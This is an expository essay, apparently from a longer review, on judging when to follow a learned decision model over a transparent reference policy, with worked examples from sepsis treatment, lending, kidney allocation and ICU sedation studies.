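An analyst cannot return a patient to an earlier hour and try another treatment, so at least one of the two paths must be predicted with a model of how patients respond, and that model can be wrong. In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) show how serious the errors can be. They used the records of 20,090 intensive-care admissions to rebuild a well-known 2018 reinforcement-learning model for sepsis. Every four hours, the sepsis model recommends amounts of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure.

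Ji and colleagues looked for states where the learned policy recommended far more aggressive treatment than clinicians usually gave. In one such state, most of the patients' measurements were close to normal. The clinicians' most common choice was 30 ml of fluid and no vasopressors, while the policy recommended 848 ml and a vasopressor dose of 0.13 µg/kg/min. The team then simulated the policy's treatment five times for a patient in that state and reviewed the results alongside her medical notes.

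The patient was recovering well from heart surgery, and her doctors were giving her drugs to remove fluid. Giving her more fluid would probably have raised her risk of fluid in the lungs. In two of the five simulated paths, she left intensive care within four hours of receiving vasopressors, which no doctor would expect.

The policy's recommendation was based on very few cases. Only six patients in that state had received the recommended treatment, and all six survived. Of the 161 who received the common treatment, 148 survived. If the two treatments were equally good, the chance of all six surviving would still be about 60%.

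The early discharges had another cause. The data covered at most 20 steps per patient, and anyone still in intensive care at the end counted as having left. The patient model therefore learned that patients could leave at almost any time. In 53% of simulated stays that ended in discharge and survival, the patient was still on vasopressors at discharge, compared with 5% in the training records.

Ji and colleagues tested whether the learned policy was responsible by simulating the clinicians' usual behaviour with the same patient model. The simulated stays were again too short, so the patient model was at fault. If some hospitals already follow a guideline, an analyst can run the same check on it by simulating the guideline and comparing the results with real stays.

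This check can still miss errors that affect only some patients. Ji and colleagues also examined a man who died of respiratory failure after doctors found advanced lung cancer. He survived in all five of the patient model's simulations, probably because the model lacked information about his cancer. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019) gives a similar example with a simulated patient. The learned policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's blood glucose was dangerously low, and the predicted result was a quick discharge. Both studies treat a surprisingly good simulated path as a reason for experts to examine the case.

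### Experiments with users

Amitai and Amir tested whether their videos help people choose the better of two agents. They recruited 74 people online and introduced them to Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. The best of three learned agents scored 110,000 points on average. The others scored about half as much, one because it had trained for less time and one because it was worse at seeing oncoming cars.

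One group watched Disagreements videos, while the other watched a separate video of each agent made with HIGHLIGHTS, an earlier method that selects moments when an agent's best action is worth much more than its second-best. Everyone compared all three pairs of agents and received ten cents for each correct choice. The group that saw disagreements chose the better agent significantly more often for every pair. In the other group, some people thought the best agent was indecisive, apparently because one clip showed its frog hopping between logs.

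In a second experiment, 45 people each saw both kinds of video, and the results were less clear. Participants watched agents drive on a motorway and had to identify which one gave more priority to, for example, speed or distance from other cars. They gave significantly more correct answers about one pair of agents with the Disagreements videos, but largely because the HIGHLIGHTS video happened to show one of those agents only in the bottom lane. On a question about the other pair, they did worse with the Disagreements videos, though not significantly. Most participants found the two kinds of video equally helpful.

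Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, studied whether people can tell if an agent has improved after an update. Participants watched an agent collect coloured balls and avoid lava on a grid, then corrected its moves. The system responded by choosing, from a small set of learned policies, one that fitted the corrections. Participants could accept or reject the new policy, and repeated the process five times. The analysis covered 280 of the 308 people recruited, in four groups:

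- 69 people saw no demonstration, and the system adopted every update automatically.
- 62 saw the old and new policies side by side on the board where they had given their corrections.
- 76 saw both policies on a randomly chosen board.
- 73 saw both policies on the board where their scores differed most.

Solomon and colleagues counted a choice as correct if the chosen policy had the higher average score across 18 boards. The group that saw the board with the largest difference did best. When an update had made the agent worse, this group chose correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for the group that saw the board they had corrected. The groups' accuracy was much closer when the update had helped. People tended to assume that their feedback had improved the agent, and seeing a board with a large loss could correct this assumption.

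The statistical tests make this result look more certain than it is. The published test statistics are too large for one observation per person, so the tests must have treated each person's repeated choices as independent. Choosing the board also required a score for the agent's performance. Participants knew and accepted that score, but in medicine people may disagree about what to count. Even with an agreed score, the board where the policies' scores differ most could mislead users if the policy that does much worse on it does better on most others.

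Contrastive explanations had no such advantage in the maze experiment by Narayanan and colleagues. Participants had memorised the rule of a player called Alice, and the contrastive trees had some leaves marked "same as Alice". Complete trees did better on speed or perceived difficulty unless the contrastive tree was smaller, and even then complete trees did no worse. Participants answered 83% to 90% of questions correctly with complete trees and 72% to 92% with contrastive ones.

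The researchers excluded 36 of their 87 recruits for failing practice questions, so the results describe people who were fairly comfortable with decision trees. Forgetting Alice's rule is unlikely to explain the contrastive trees' poor results, since 98% of participants recalled it correctly halfway through that part of the experiment.

The studies may have reached different results because their tasks differed. Someone choosing between two agents needs to know only how they differ. If both agents take the same actions throughout a run, they get the same score, so a video can omit that run without hiding anything relevant to the choice. Someone predicting an agent's next move also needs to know what it does where it agrees with the reference agent, Alice. With a contrastive tree, the person predicting may reach a leaf marked "same as Alice" and then have to work out Alice's move, while a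 complete tree of the same size shows the move directly.

Judging an update is closer to choosing an agent, but it also depends on which situations the user wants the agent to have improved in. When Solomon and colleagues scored the same choices by performance on the corrected board alone, the group that had seen that board did best. For updates that helped on that board, this group chose correctly 89.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for the group that saw the largest difference. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) found that people work out an agent's policy in different ways in different contexts, and that matching the examples to the way people reasoned could improve their predictions.

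The studies differed in other ways besides the task. The videos showed what happened after each disagreement, whereas the trees gave only a move. Amitai and Amir compared their videos with selected clips of each agent, while Narayanan and colleagues compared their contrastive trees with a full description of the policy. That description was short because the researchers had generated the policy from a few simple rules instead of training it. Fully describing a learned model might take a tree with hundreds of leaves.

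Asking people how satisfied they are with an explanation is a poor substitute for testing them on the task. Van der Waa and colleagues asked 82 people which explanations they preferred, but did not test whether those explanations helped anyone predict or judge the agent. Participants tended to prefer detailed explanations of the agent's whole strategy to explanations of a single action. In the study by Solomon and colleagues, the groups that saw demonstrations reported similar satisfaction, even though some groups were much better than others at spotting harmful updates.

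The experiments favour showing a hospital committee that is choosing between a model and its current guideline cases where the two lead to different outcomes, as long as the simulated outcomes are credible. A nurse who has to predict the model's next recommendation would probably do better with a complete tree, if there is one small enough to read.

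## Which decisions still rest on the model alone

A loan officer who follows a model against the lender's credit policy cannot give the policy as her reason. Yet any benefit the lender gets from using the model instead of the policy must come from cases where the two disagree.

### Where the model's advantage arises

Let $R(x,a)$ be the result of making decision $a$ on case $x$. It could be 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one, or it could be a profit. The model's average advantage over the reference policy is

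$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(x,f(x))-R(x,\pi_0(x))\right]$$

Wherever $f(x)=\pi_0(x)$, the two terms are equal and cancel. If $D$ is the disagreement region, the advantage is therefore

$$\Pr[x\in D]\;\mathbb{E}\left[R(x,f(x))-R(x,\pi_0(x))\mid x\in D\right]$$

This holds as long as the result depends only on the case and the decision, and no decision affects later cases.

Suppose the credit policy is right on 800 of 1,000 applications, the model is right on 850, and they disagree on 100. Each decision is either to approve or to refuse, so when they disagree, either the model or the policy is right. If the model is right in $m$ of the 100 disagreements, the policy is right in $100-m$. They are right equally often when they agree, so $m-(100-m)=50$ and $m=75$.

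| | 100 disagreements | 900 agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 75 | 775 |
| Credit policy right | 25 | 775 |
| Both wrong | 0 | 125 |

The model is right 86% of the time when the policy agrees with it but only 75% of the time when the policy disagrees. An officer who overrides the policy because the model is "85% accurate" is using the wrong figure. The table also shows that agreement gives little protection against errors, since the credit policy agrees with 125 of the model's 150 wrong decisions.

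With more than two options, such as several drug doses, both policies can be wrong when they disagree. The model's whole advantage still comes from the cases where they disagree, but the overall accuracies are no longer enough to determine how often the model is right in those cases.

Counting correct decisions can also hide which decisions make money. Suppose, as before, that a loan earns $1,000 if the borrower repays and loses $6,000 if she defaults. Of the 50 applicants whom only the model approves, 40 would repay and 10 would default. The model is right about 80% of them, but lending to them loses $20,000. Of the 50 whom only the policy approves, 15 would repay and 35 would default, so refusing them saves $195,000. Overall, the lender does $175,000 better with the model than with the policy, but would do even better by following the model only when it refuses someone the policy would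 approve, and the policy otherwise.

### When one decision affects the next

In intensive care, the model's early decisions change the states in which it makes later ones. Sham Kakade and John Langford proved a result in 2002, now called the performance difference lemma, that extends the calculation to such cases. Let $V_0(s)$ be the total reward expected from following the reference policy from state $s$ onwards. Let $Q_0(s,a)$ be the total expected from taking action $a$ first and following the reference afterwards. The *advantage* of the action is

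$$A_0(s,a)=Q_0(s,a)-V_0(s)$$

Kakade and Langford stated the lemma for rewards that count for less the later they arrive. For a run of $T$ steps without that discount, with $J$ for a policy's expected total reward, it becomes

$$J(f)-J(\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{f}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}A_0\left(s_t,f(s_t)\right)\right]$$

The average is over runs in which the model acts. The formula holds because the difference can be built up one step at a time. If the model controls the first $k$ steps of each run and the reference policy controls the rest, raising $k$ by one changes only which policy acts at step $k+1$. The expected reward changes by the average advantage of the model's action at that step. Raising $k$ from 0 to $T$ replaces the reference with the model throughout the run, so these changes add up to the difference in expected reward between the two policies.

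If the reference is deterministic and the model chooses the same action, the advantage is zero, because taking that action and then following the reference is just following the reference. Suppose 70% of patients would survive under a guideline. In the third hour, the model starts vasopressin earlier than the guideline would, which raises expected survival to 73% if treatment then follows the guideline. In the fifth hour, the model continues a drug that the guideline would stop, which lowers expected survival to 72%. If the model's choices match the guideline's in every other hour, survival under the model is 72%, and the two-point gain is the sum of +3 and −1.

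The reference policy has to be deterministic for the model to gain nothing over it where the two agree. If a guideline allowed either of two drugs and doctors chose between them at random, a model that always picked the better drug would do better than the doctors without ever breaking the guideline.

The lemma also explains why Ross and colleagues can bound an imitator's extra loss by $uT\epsilon$. Only steps where the imitator departs from the expert can add to the loss. There are $T\epsilon$ such steps on average, and each adds at most $u$.

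The lemma is less useful for deciding which departures to keep. Suppose a model gives less fluid in the second hour because it will start a vasopressor in the third, and the guideline would not start one. The advantage of giving less fluid is calculated as if the guideline made every later decision, so it might be −2 points, while the advantage of starting the vasopressor is +5. If an analyst removed the fluid change because of its negative score, the patient's condition in the third hour would also change, and the vasopressor might no longer help.

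### Rules that decide the easy cases

A developer can build a system in which readable rules decide some cases and a black box decides the others, instead of comparing a model with a policy after the model is built. Wang (2019), in *Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute*, calls one such system a hybrid rule set. A case that meets any positive rule gets a yes. Otherwise, a case that meets any negative rule gets a no, and the black box decides the rest. In an example for heart disease, one negative rule covers patients over 40 whose chest pain is not of a particular type. The system predicts no disease for these patients unless they also meet a positive rule, and either way it doesn't use the black box.

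*Coverage* is the share of cases that the rules decide. Wang's method looks for the rules that minimise

$$\ell+\theta_1\Omega-\theta_2\frac{s}{N}$$

Here $\ell$ is the share of $N$ training cases that the combined system gets wrong, $\Omega$ is the number of rules, and $s$ is the number of cases the rules cover. The developer sets $\theta_1$, the penalty for each rule, and $\theta_2$, the reward for coverage. With $\theta_1=0.01$ and $\theta_2=0.1$, a rule that covers 200 more of 1,000 cases adds a reward of 0.02 and a penalty of 0.01, so it is worth adding if it causes fewer than ten extra errors.

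The search starts with no rules and repeatedly adds or removes one. To avoid getting stuck, it occasionally accepts a worse set, but less often as it goes on. It uses the black box's predictions on the training cases and needs no access to the model's internal workings.

Wang tested the method on five datasets, using up to three kinds of black box on each. The table gives the largest coverage that did not reduce accuracy on test data, with a range where results differed between black boxes.

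| Prediction | Black-box accuracy | Coverage at no cost | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of violence on young people | 90–91% | 61–82% | 1–2 |
| Credit-card default | 82% | 89–91% | 3–4 |
| Reoffending after prison | 69–74% | 65–82% | 1–2 |
| Hospital readmission with diabetes | 64% | 10–26% | 4–5 |
| Whether a restaurant review is positive | 76% | 43% | 2 |

The high coverage for credit cards is less impressive than it looks because about 78% of the customers in that dataset did not default. A single rule predicting that nobody will default would come within four points of the black box's accuracy. Wang also appears to have picked the largest coverage using the test data, which would make the figures somewhat too high.

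The combined system can differ from the black box only where a rule applies and gives a different answer. Using the rules does not lower accuracy if they are right at least as often as the black box in those cases. If the rules changed the black box's decision for 60 people, and the rules were right about 30 of them and the black box about the other 30, accuracy would stay the same even though 60 people would get a different decision.

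A rule that makes the decision explains it exactly, unlike a surrogate, but the decision can still be wrong. The rules for reviews are lists of words, and the system checks the positive list first. It classifies a review that calls the food "not good" as positive because "good" is on that list.

Readable rules can also expose faults in the data. Wang applied the method to 51,228 medical fundraising campaigns that ran between October 2016 and June 2018, to predict which would raise less than 10% of their target. A neural network that used the first week of activity was 96% accurate. A system in which seven rules decided 82% of cases was 77% accurate, but the rules used only what was known on launch day. One rule predicts failure for every campaign launched in June. Since the records end in June 2018, some of those campaigns may not have had time to raise the money.

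*Hybrid Predictive Model* (Wang and Lin, 2019) extends the approach to linear models. Wang and Lin also count the conditions in the rules instead of the rules, because long rules that cover only a few cases tend to fit chance patterns in the training data. In 2020, Danqing Pan, Wang and Satoshi Hara proposed companion rule lists, which let the user choose, for each case, between the black box's prediction and a readable rule that may be slightly less accurate.

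### Kidneys that the rules leave unsettled

In Wang's systems, the black box decides any case the rules do not cover. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving such cases to people instead. The paper is about donated kidneys, nearly 30% of which were never transplanted in the United States in 2023.

National rules rank the compatible patients for each kidney, and a procurement organisation offers it to them in that order. If the organisation expects too many refusals before the kidney deteriorates, it can offer the kidney out of sequence, bypassing patients with higher priority. Pollack and colleagues used records from 2016 to 2019 and from 2023 to mid-2025 to predict whether one of the first 100 patients on the list would accept a kidney. They trained their models on 100,674 kidneys and tested them on 21,574. Patients among the first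 100 had accepted 65.5% of the test kidneys.

Let $p$ be the probability of early acceptance. Keeping a kidney in sequence when nobody accepts it early has a cost of 1, and sending it out of sequence when someone would have accepted it has a cost of $\beta$. The expected costs are $1-p$ for keeping it in sequence and $\beta p$ for sending it out, so it should stay in sequence when

$$p\ge\frac{1}{1+\beta}$$

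The team chose $\beta=0.5$, which puts the threshold at two-thirds.

The two readable models are a decision tree and a set of 80 rules taken from a random forest. Each branch or rule has a 99% confidence interval for the acceptance rate, calculated from a further 21,573 kidneys not used in training. A readable model recommends an action only if the whole interval lies on one side of two-thirds. When several forest rules apply, the interval runs from their lowest lower limit to their highest upper limit.

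The system follows a recommendation if both models make it, or if one model makes it and the other makes none. If neither model recommends an action, or they recommend opposite ones, the system defers the kidney to a reviewer. For example, it defers one group of fairly good kidneys with some scarring because the tree's interval for them runs from 49% to 71% and no forest rule covers them.

| Basis for the decision | Test kidneys | Accuracy of readable rules | Accuracy of XGBoost |
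|---|---|---|---|
| Both readable models | 17,121 (79.4%) | 84.9% | 85.3% |
| Tree only | 1,689 (7.8%) | 56.5% | 65.8% |
| Forest rules only | 1,371 (6.4%) | 60.6% | 65.3% |
| Deferred | 1,393 (6.5%) | none | 70.4% |

The readable rules made the decision for 93.5% of the kidneys. They deferred the other 6.5% to XGBoost, a black box that combines many decision trees, which took the place of a human reviewer. Together, the rules and XGBoost were 80.2% accurate, compared with 81.5% for XGBoost alone, and their average cost was 9.1% higher. No person reviewed the deferred kidneys, so the experiment doesn't show how the rules would work with a doctor.

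About two-thirds of the extra cost came from the 14.2% of kidneys on which only one readable model made a recommendation. If the system had deferred those too, the rules would have settled 79.4% of the kidneys at a cost only 3.1% above XGBoost's.

The system defers a kidney to a reviewer when the evidence for its own rules is uncertain or contradictory, not when the rules and XGBoost disagree. It never checks XGBoost's decision before acting on a rule. Among the 1,689 kidneys that the tree decided alone, XGBoost was more accurate by 9.3 percentage points. For a gap that large, the two must have disagreed on at least about 155 of these kidneys, none of which went to a reviewer. A developer who wanted a person to see the disagreements would have to run XGBoost on every kidney and compare its decisions with the tree's.

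The confidence intervals are also easy to misread because they describe groups, not individual kidneys. One branch of the tree keeps a group of kidneys in sequence because the interval for the share that would find a patient among the first 100 runs from 68% to 76%. The group's average is clear enough to act on, but between a quarter and a third of these kidneys would probably not find a patient that early.

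Most deferred kidneys are of middling quality. Doctors grade donor kidneys on an index from 0 to 100%, where lower is better. Both readable models recommended the same action for over 93% of kidneys at either end of the scale, but the system deferred 16% of those between 60% and 70%. XGBoost did better on the deferred kidneys than on those settled by a single readable model. Pollack and colleagues hypothesize that some deferred cases follow patterns too complicated for the rules, while the others are hard for any model to predict.

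Pollack and colleagues also asked a language-model agent to compare the 113 rules behind the recommendations with medical research. The agent proposed keeping 62 rules, sending the cases covered by another 43 to doctors, and considering the opposite action for the remaining eight. One of the eight sends some otherwise good kidneys out of sequence because of very high creatinine, a sign of acute injury. The agent cited studies in which such kidneys did well after transplant. But the rule predicts whether patients' doctors will accept a kidney, not how well it will work. If doctors continue to refuse injured kidneys, keeping those kidneys in sequence could lead to more waste, even if they would work well. The researchers describe the audit as a proof of concept that needs clinical review.

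### Outcomes that nobody observed

The system recommended out-of-sequence offers for 1,920 of the 2,738 better-quality test kidneys that had been thrown away. It is unknown how many of the 1,920 those offers would have saved. Pollack and colleagues left out donors with a recorded out-of-sequence offer, so their data cannot show how often such offers succeed.

The same gap affects the loan example, where the calculation assumed that the lender knows which decisions were right. If the lender has always followed its credit policy, it knows whether approved applicants repaid but not whether the people it refused would have. It therefore has outcomes for the 50 applicants whom only the policy approved, but not for the 50 whom only the model would approve. If the model is right about 35 of the 50 with known outcomes, it could be right about 35 to 85 of the 100 disagreements. It could make anywhere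 from 30 fewer correct decisions than the policy to 70 more.

When the model and the transparent policy make the same decision, a missing outcome does not affect the comparison between them. An experiment can therefore be limited to the cases where they disagree, which makes it cheaper. The lender could approve a random sample of the 50 applicants whom only the model would accept and see how many repay, without changing its decisions on other applicants. In medicine, a trial could randomise only the patients for whom a model and a guideline recommend different treatments.

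Without a trial, researchers often look at whether patients did better when their clinicians happened to do what a model would have recommended. Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026) show how hard the results are to interpret in *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*. They trained two policies on records of 47,144 intensive care stays to recommend hourly doses of opioids and three kinds of sedative. One policy aimed only to reduce pain. The other also aimed to keep patients alive until 30 days after discharge and gave death ten times the weight of pain. Training penalised both policies for straying from clinicians' doses.

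For each stay, the researchers measured agreement between clinician and policy as

$$C=1-\frac{1}{4T}\sum_{k=1}^{4}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\left|a_{t,k}-\hat a_{t,k}\right|}{a_k^{\max}}$$

where $a_{t,k}$ is the dose of drug type $k$ that the clinician gave in hour $t$, $\hat a_{t,k}$ is the policy's dose, and $a_k^{\max}$ is the largest recorded dose. Both policies agreed closely with clinicians on average. But greater agreement with the pain-only policy went with more deaths (a rank correlation of 0.119), while greater agreement with the other policy went with fewer (−0.316).

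The policies were therefore not interchangeable, despite their high average agreement. Dividing the difference in dose by the largest recorded dose makes the score look better than it might otherwise. If the largest dose is 100 units and a clinician gives 5, a policy that recommends 10 scores 95% for that drug and hour, despite doubling the dose. The policies differed most for patients with several other illnesses. For these patients, the pain-only policy tended to recommend more opioids and less of the sedative propofol, while the other policy did the reverse.

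Neither correlation shows that following a policy would change how many patients die. For example, a drug might have no effect on survival, but clinicians might give high doses to very sick patients, of whom 30% die, and low doses to the others, of whom 5% die. A policy that recommends high doses for everyone agrees with clinicians mainly on the very sick, so agreement with it goes with more deaths. Agreement with a policy of low doses for everyone goes with fewer deaths, even though both policies would lead to the same number of deaths. Something similar may explain part of the sedation result, since the pain-only policy's doses resembled those that clinicians gave to patients with more illnesses. Romero-Hernández and Camara call their findings preliminary and say they show associations, not causes.

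Adjusting for how sick patients are helps, but it accounts only for differences that researchers record. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* compares policies trained on different rewards, including one based on how discharge summaries describe each patient's course. The analysis adjusts for age, organ failure, other illnesses, lactate, a measure of shock and ventilator use. When treatment was one standard deviation further from the summary-based policy, the odds of death in hospital were about 1.6 times as high. The result was almost the same for a policy rewarded only for survival, so this test could not distinguish the two policies by mortality.

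The adjustment uses patients' condition at the start. If a patient gets worse on the second day, her doctors will probably give her more drugs, which moves her treatment further from any policy that recommended a light one. If she later died, her death would count in that policy's favour even if the extra drugs did no harm. The paper warns that its estimates are associations, not causal effects.

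Both studies also compare a model with clinicians across all patients, including those for whom a written guideline would recommend the same treatment as the model. To find out whether to follow the model over the guideline, an analyst should consider only patients for whom the two recommend different treatments, and compare those who received the model's treatment with similar patients who received the guideline's. This leaves far fewer patients, and unrecorded differences between the two groups could still bias the result.

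### Relying on a record without understanding

A good trial or a long record might show that a model is usually right when it departs from the reference policy. Whether that justifies following the model without knowing why it departs is partly a philosophical question.

Philosophers who hold a view called computational reliabilism think people are justified in believing a program's results if the process behind them yields trustworthy results most of the time. Doboszewski and Elder (2026) defend a version of this view in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*. They point out that scientists can establish trust in an instrument such as a microscope without fully understanding how it works.

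Doboszewski and Elder use the imaging of black holes as their example. A network of radio telescopes collects so little information about each black hole that many different images would fit the data, so algorithms have to add assumptions to produce one. Astronomers now collect data faster than they can analyse them, and machine learning could speed up the analysis. Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers can rely on machine-learning methods they cannot explain, but only where other methods independently check the results.

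That condition is harder to meet in the disagreement region. A credit policy that experts wrote without using the model is an independent check, and the model fails that check wherever the two disagree. The lender then needs another check, such as later repayments or the opinion of an expert who has not seen the model's answer. A second model trained on the same records would be a weak check. Doboszewski and Elder have a related worry about their own field. They think the main risk of using machine learning there comes from physical simulations that nobody fully understands, because the learned methods could inherit the simulations' faults.

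A track record also has to come from the cases in which the officer needs the model, which are the disagreements. The model's 85% accuracy on all loans includes 900 applications on which she does not need it. In the 100 disagreements it was right 75 times, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 66% to 83%. The rarer a kind of case is, the less its record can support following the model. If the record holds only eight disagreements for one kind of applicant, and the model got six of them right, the interval is 41% to 93%.

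Critics of relying on opaque models object that a good record does not show when a model will stop being reliable. Someone who understands how a model works can judge when it will be reliable, but the user of an opaque model may learn that conditions have changed only from its mistakes. The pneumonia model that Caruana and colleagues described would have had an excellent record on asthmatic patients, because hospitals had always sent them to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to send these patients home would have removed the treatment that made its predictions accurate.

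A reliabilist can reply that this was a poor test of reliability, because it used records from a time when nobody acted on the predictions. A trial in which doctors acted on them would have revealed the problem, but only after some patients had been harmed. The reply works better when mistakes do little harm and are quickly discovered, as with small loans, than when they are fatal.

Wood and Rebera (2026) argue in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that, other things being equal, people should not use an opaque system unless it clearly improves results or saves effort. They see judgement as a limited resource that tiredness and overload can exhaust. In their example, a military commander can handle the threats she faces now but expects to be overwhelmed if the enemy opens another front. She may hand some tasks, such as intercepting incoming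 missiles, to an opaque system if predictable systems and her colleagues cannot relieve her enough. Even then, she should limit where and when it operates, and limit it more strictly the less she knows about it.

This argument gives the black box a different role than in hybrid systems. Wang uses the black box for cases that are too hard for the rules, and Pollack and colleagues want to use rules for the easy cases so that experts have time for the hard ones. Wood and Rebera's reason for using an opaque system is that people would otherwise judge badly, so a model that is worse than a rested expert could still be worth following when the expert is tired at the end of a long night.

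They also argue that experienced users can learn when to trust an opaque system, as a handler learns to notice small signs that something is wrong with an animal. Sometimes a user can check the output directly. If a system flags a man as a threat, a guard who sees on video that he is unarmed does not need to know why it flagged him. A loan officer cannot check a prediction this way, because an application does not show whether the applicant will repay.

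A loan officer would have to learn from experience when to follow the model against the credit policy, and disagreements between the two provide little of it. In 2009, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued that intuition becomes skilled only when a situation has regular patterns and people get good feedback on their judgements. If the officer overrules the model and refuses a loan, she never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid. If she follows the model and approves one, a default may take years to happen. Most of her experience with the model will come from applications on which it agreed with the policy, and this could make her confident without teaching her what to do when they disagree.

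## Reducing the part that no rule explains

A lender that cannot explain why its model departs from the credit policy can try to reduce the unexplained part. It can build a new policy that differs from the old one only in a few stated ways. Or it can use the learned model to find what the readable policy is missing, then improve that policy. Wang's hybrid rule sets instead leave the black box unchanged and use readable rules to decide some of its cases.

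### Changing only a few coefficients

Weisenthal, Thurston and Ertefaie (2023), in *Relative Sparsity for Medical Decision Problems*, developed a method for building a treatment policy that differs from the standard of care in only a few coefficients. The decision is whether to give a treatment, such as a vasopressor for low blood pressure. The probability of treatment depends on a weighted sum of the patient's measurements:

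$$\pi_\beta(\text{treat}\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta^{T}s}}{1+e^{\beta^{T}s}}$$

Here $s$ lists the measurements and $\beta$ lists their weights, or coefficients. The sum $\beta^{T}s$ is the log-odds of treatment.

The method first fits this formula to records of what clinicians did, which gives a set of coefficients $b$ for the standard of care. This "standard of care" is therefore an estimate of clinicians' habits and not a written guideline. The method then looks for the new coefficients that maximise

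$$V(\beta)-\lambda\sum_{k}\left|\beta_k-b_k\right|$$

$V(\beta)$ is the expected reward under the new policy, such as patients' average blood pressure 15 minutes later. The second term is a penalty of $\lambda$ for every unit by which a coefficient moves from its old value.

Suppose a policy uses only blood pressure and heart rate, both scaled so that 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The clinicians' coefficients are −1.0 for blood pressure and 0.2 for heart rate, so they treat patients more often when blood pressure is low and slightly more often when heart rate is high. The new policy keeps the blood-pressure coefficient at −1.0 and raises the heart-rate coefficient to 0.7.

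For a patient with an average heart rate, the two policies give the same probability of treatment, whatever her blood pressure. If her blood pressure is average but her heart rate is two standard deviations above average, the new policy raises the log-odds from 0.4 to 1.4 and the probability of treatment from 60% to 80%. A doctor can describe the whole change by saying that the new policy gives more weight to heart rate. The log-odds differ by exactly 0.5 times the scaled heart rate, so the doctor can also calculate the difference for any patient.

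With $\lambda=2$ and a reward measured in millimetres of mercury (mmHg), the change in the heart-rate coefficient incurs a penalty of 2 × 0.5 = 1 mmHg, so it is worthwhile only if it raises average blood pressure by more than that. Moving the blood-pressure coefficient by 0.1 would add a penalty of 0.2 mmHg, so if the move raised average blood pressure by only 0.05 mmHg, the method would leave that coefficient unchanged. Because the penalty is $\lambda$ per unit for even the smallest move, coefficients whose changes would add little reward stay exactly at their old values.

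A penalty on the KL divergence can also keep a treatment policy close to the standard of care. But it allows every coefficient to shift a little, so a doctor might have nine small changes to interpret. Weisenthal and colleagues call the remaining difference between the policy and the standard of care a black box.

Their own penalty also limits the size of each change. This matters because the policy with the highest reward treats everyone with an expected benefit and nobody else, and the formula can approach that certainty only if at least one coefficient grows without limit. If the penalty only counted changed coefficients, a single changed coefficient could grow until the others made no difference, even though they kept their old values.

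To estimate the reward from past records, the method gives more weight to patients whose actual treatment is more likely under the new policy than under the old one. The patient with the fast heart had a 60% chance of treatment under the old policy and has an 80% chance under the new one. Her outcome is weighted by 0.8/0.6, or about 1.33, if she was treated, and by 0.2/0.4, or 0.5, if she was not. The estimate is sound only if the records include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome.

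In a simulation with nine measurements, the effect of treatment depended strongly on one measurement and weakly on another. Across 500 datasets of 1,000 patients each, the method changed the coefficient of the first in 97% of datasets and that of the second in 27%. It also changed the coefficient of each of the seven irrelevant measurements in 10% to 12% of datasets, so even a short list of changes can include one that arose by chance.

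### What changed on hospital records

Weisenthal and colleagues applied the method to records of about 4,700 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital whose mean arterial pressure, an average over the heartbeat, had fallen below 60 mmHg. The policy used nine measurements observed over 15 minutes and then chose whether to give the patient a vasopressor for the next 15. Most patients were already on one by then, so the choice was usually whether to continue it. The reward was the patient's blood pressure at the end of the half hour.

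The team asked for a policy that improved the reward by at least two standard errors while changing about one coefficient. The resulting policy changed only the coefficient for blood pressure. It raised the expected final pressure from 57.46 to 59.89 mmHg, just under the 60 mmHg that the vital organs need.

The direction of the change is odd. Clinicians were more likely to treat patients whose pressure was lower. The new coefficient is close to zero, so how far a patient's pressure has fallen has almost no effect on the policy's decisions. Without any penalty, the best policy would treat everyone and favour patients with higher pressure.

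The researchers suggest that the records may lack important information, such as whether a patient has sepsis or is bleeding. Patients with sepsis might have lower blood pressure and respond less to vasopressors than patients who are bleeding. If the records do not separate the two groups, a higher starting pressure will look like a reason to treat. The reward is also too simple, because it counts blood pressure but not the harm vasopressors can do, such as cutting off blood flow to organs or disturbing the heart's rhythm.

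A doctor who reads this policy knows which coefficient to question, as the doctors did with the rule about asthma and pneumonia. But changing one coefficient, such as the one for blood pressure, can still affect almost every patient, because every patient has a blood pressure. The number of changed coefficients measures the length of the explanation, so the analyst still needs the agreement rate to find out how many decisions would change. In 2022, Jiayu Yao and colleagues proposed a method that instead keeps the list of differing actions short. Weisenthal and colleagues object that this method leaves the difference between the two policies' parameters a black box.

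### How certain the change is

A doctor might also ask whether the changed coefficient reflects a real pattern or chance. Weisenthal, Thurston and Ertefaie (2026), in *Inference for relative sparsity*, developed confidence intervals for the method and extended it to a series of decisions. Their objective has two penalties:

$$V(\beta)-\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(\beta,b)-\lambda\sum_k w_k\left|\beta_k-b_k\right|$$

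The KL term keeps the new policy close to the standard of care, and the last term determines which coefficients change. The weight $w_k$ is larger for coefficients that barely moved in a preliminary fit without the last term, so the method penalizes changes to those coefficients more strongly.

The KL term is included because the coefficients that maximise reward alone grow without limit, and a confidence interval requires a finite value to estimate. In a simulation, the best value of one coefficient was −6.33 when $\gamma$ was 0.01 and −0.13 when $\gamma$ was 3, and the average width of its confidence interval fell from 2.82 to 0.27. The interval therefore describes the best policy at whatever closeness to current care the analyst chooses.

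The team also split the patients in half, using one half to decide which coefficients to change and the other to estimate them. If they had used the same patients for both, the interval would not have accounted for their picking the coefficient that looked most promising.

For the hospital data, they considered two decisions in the first 45 minutes of low blood pressure. The method again changed only the coefficient for blood pressure. These are the estimates from the second half of the data, with 2,352 patients:

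| | Blood-pressure coefficient | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of care | −0.070 | −0.159 to 0.019 |
| Suggested policy | 0.132 | −0.136 to 0.400 |

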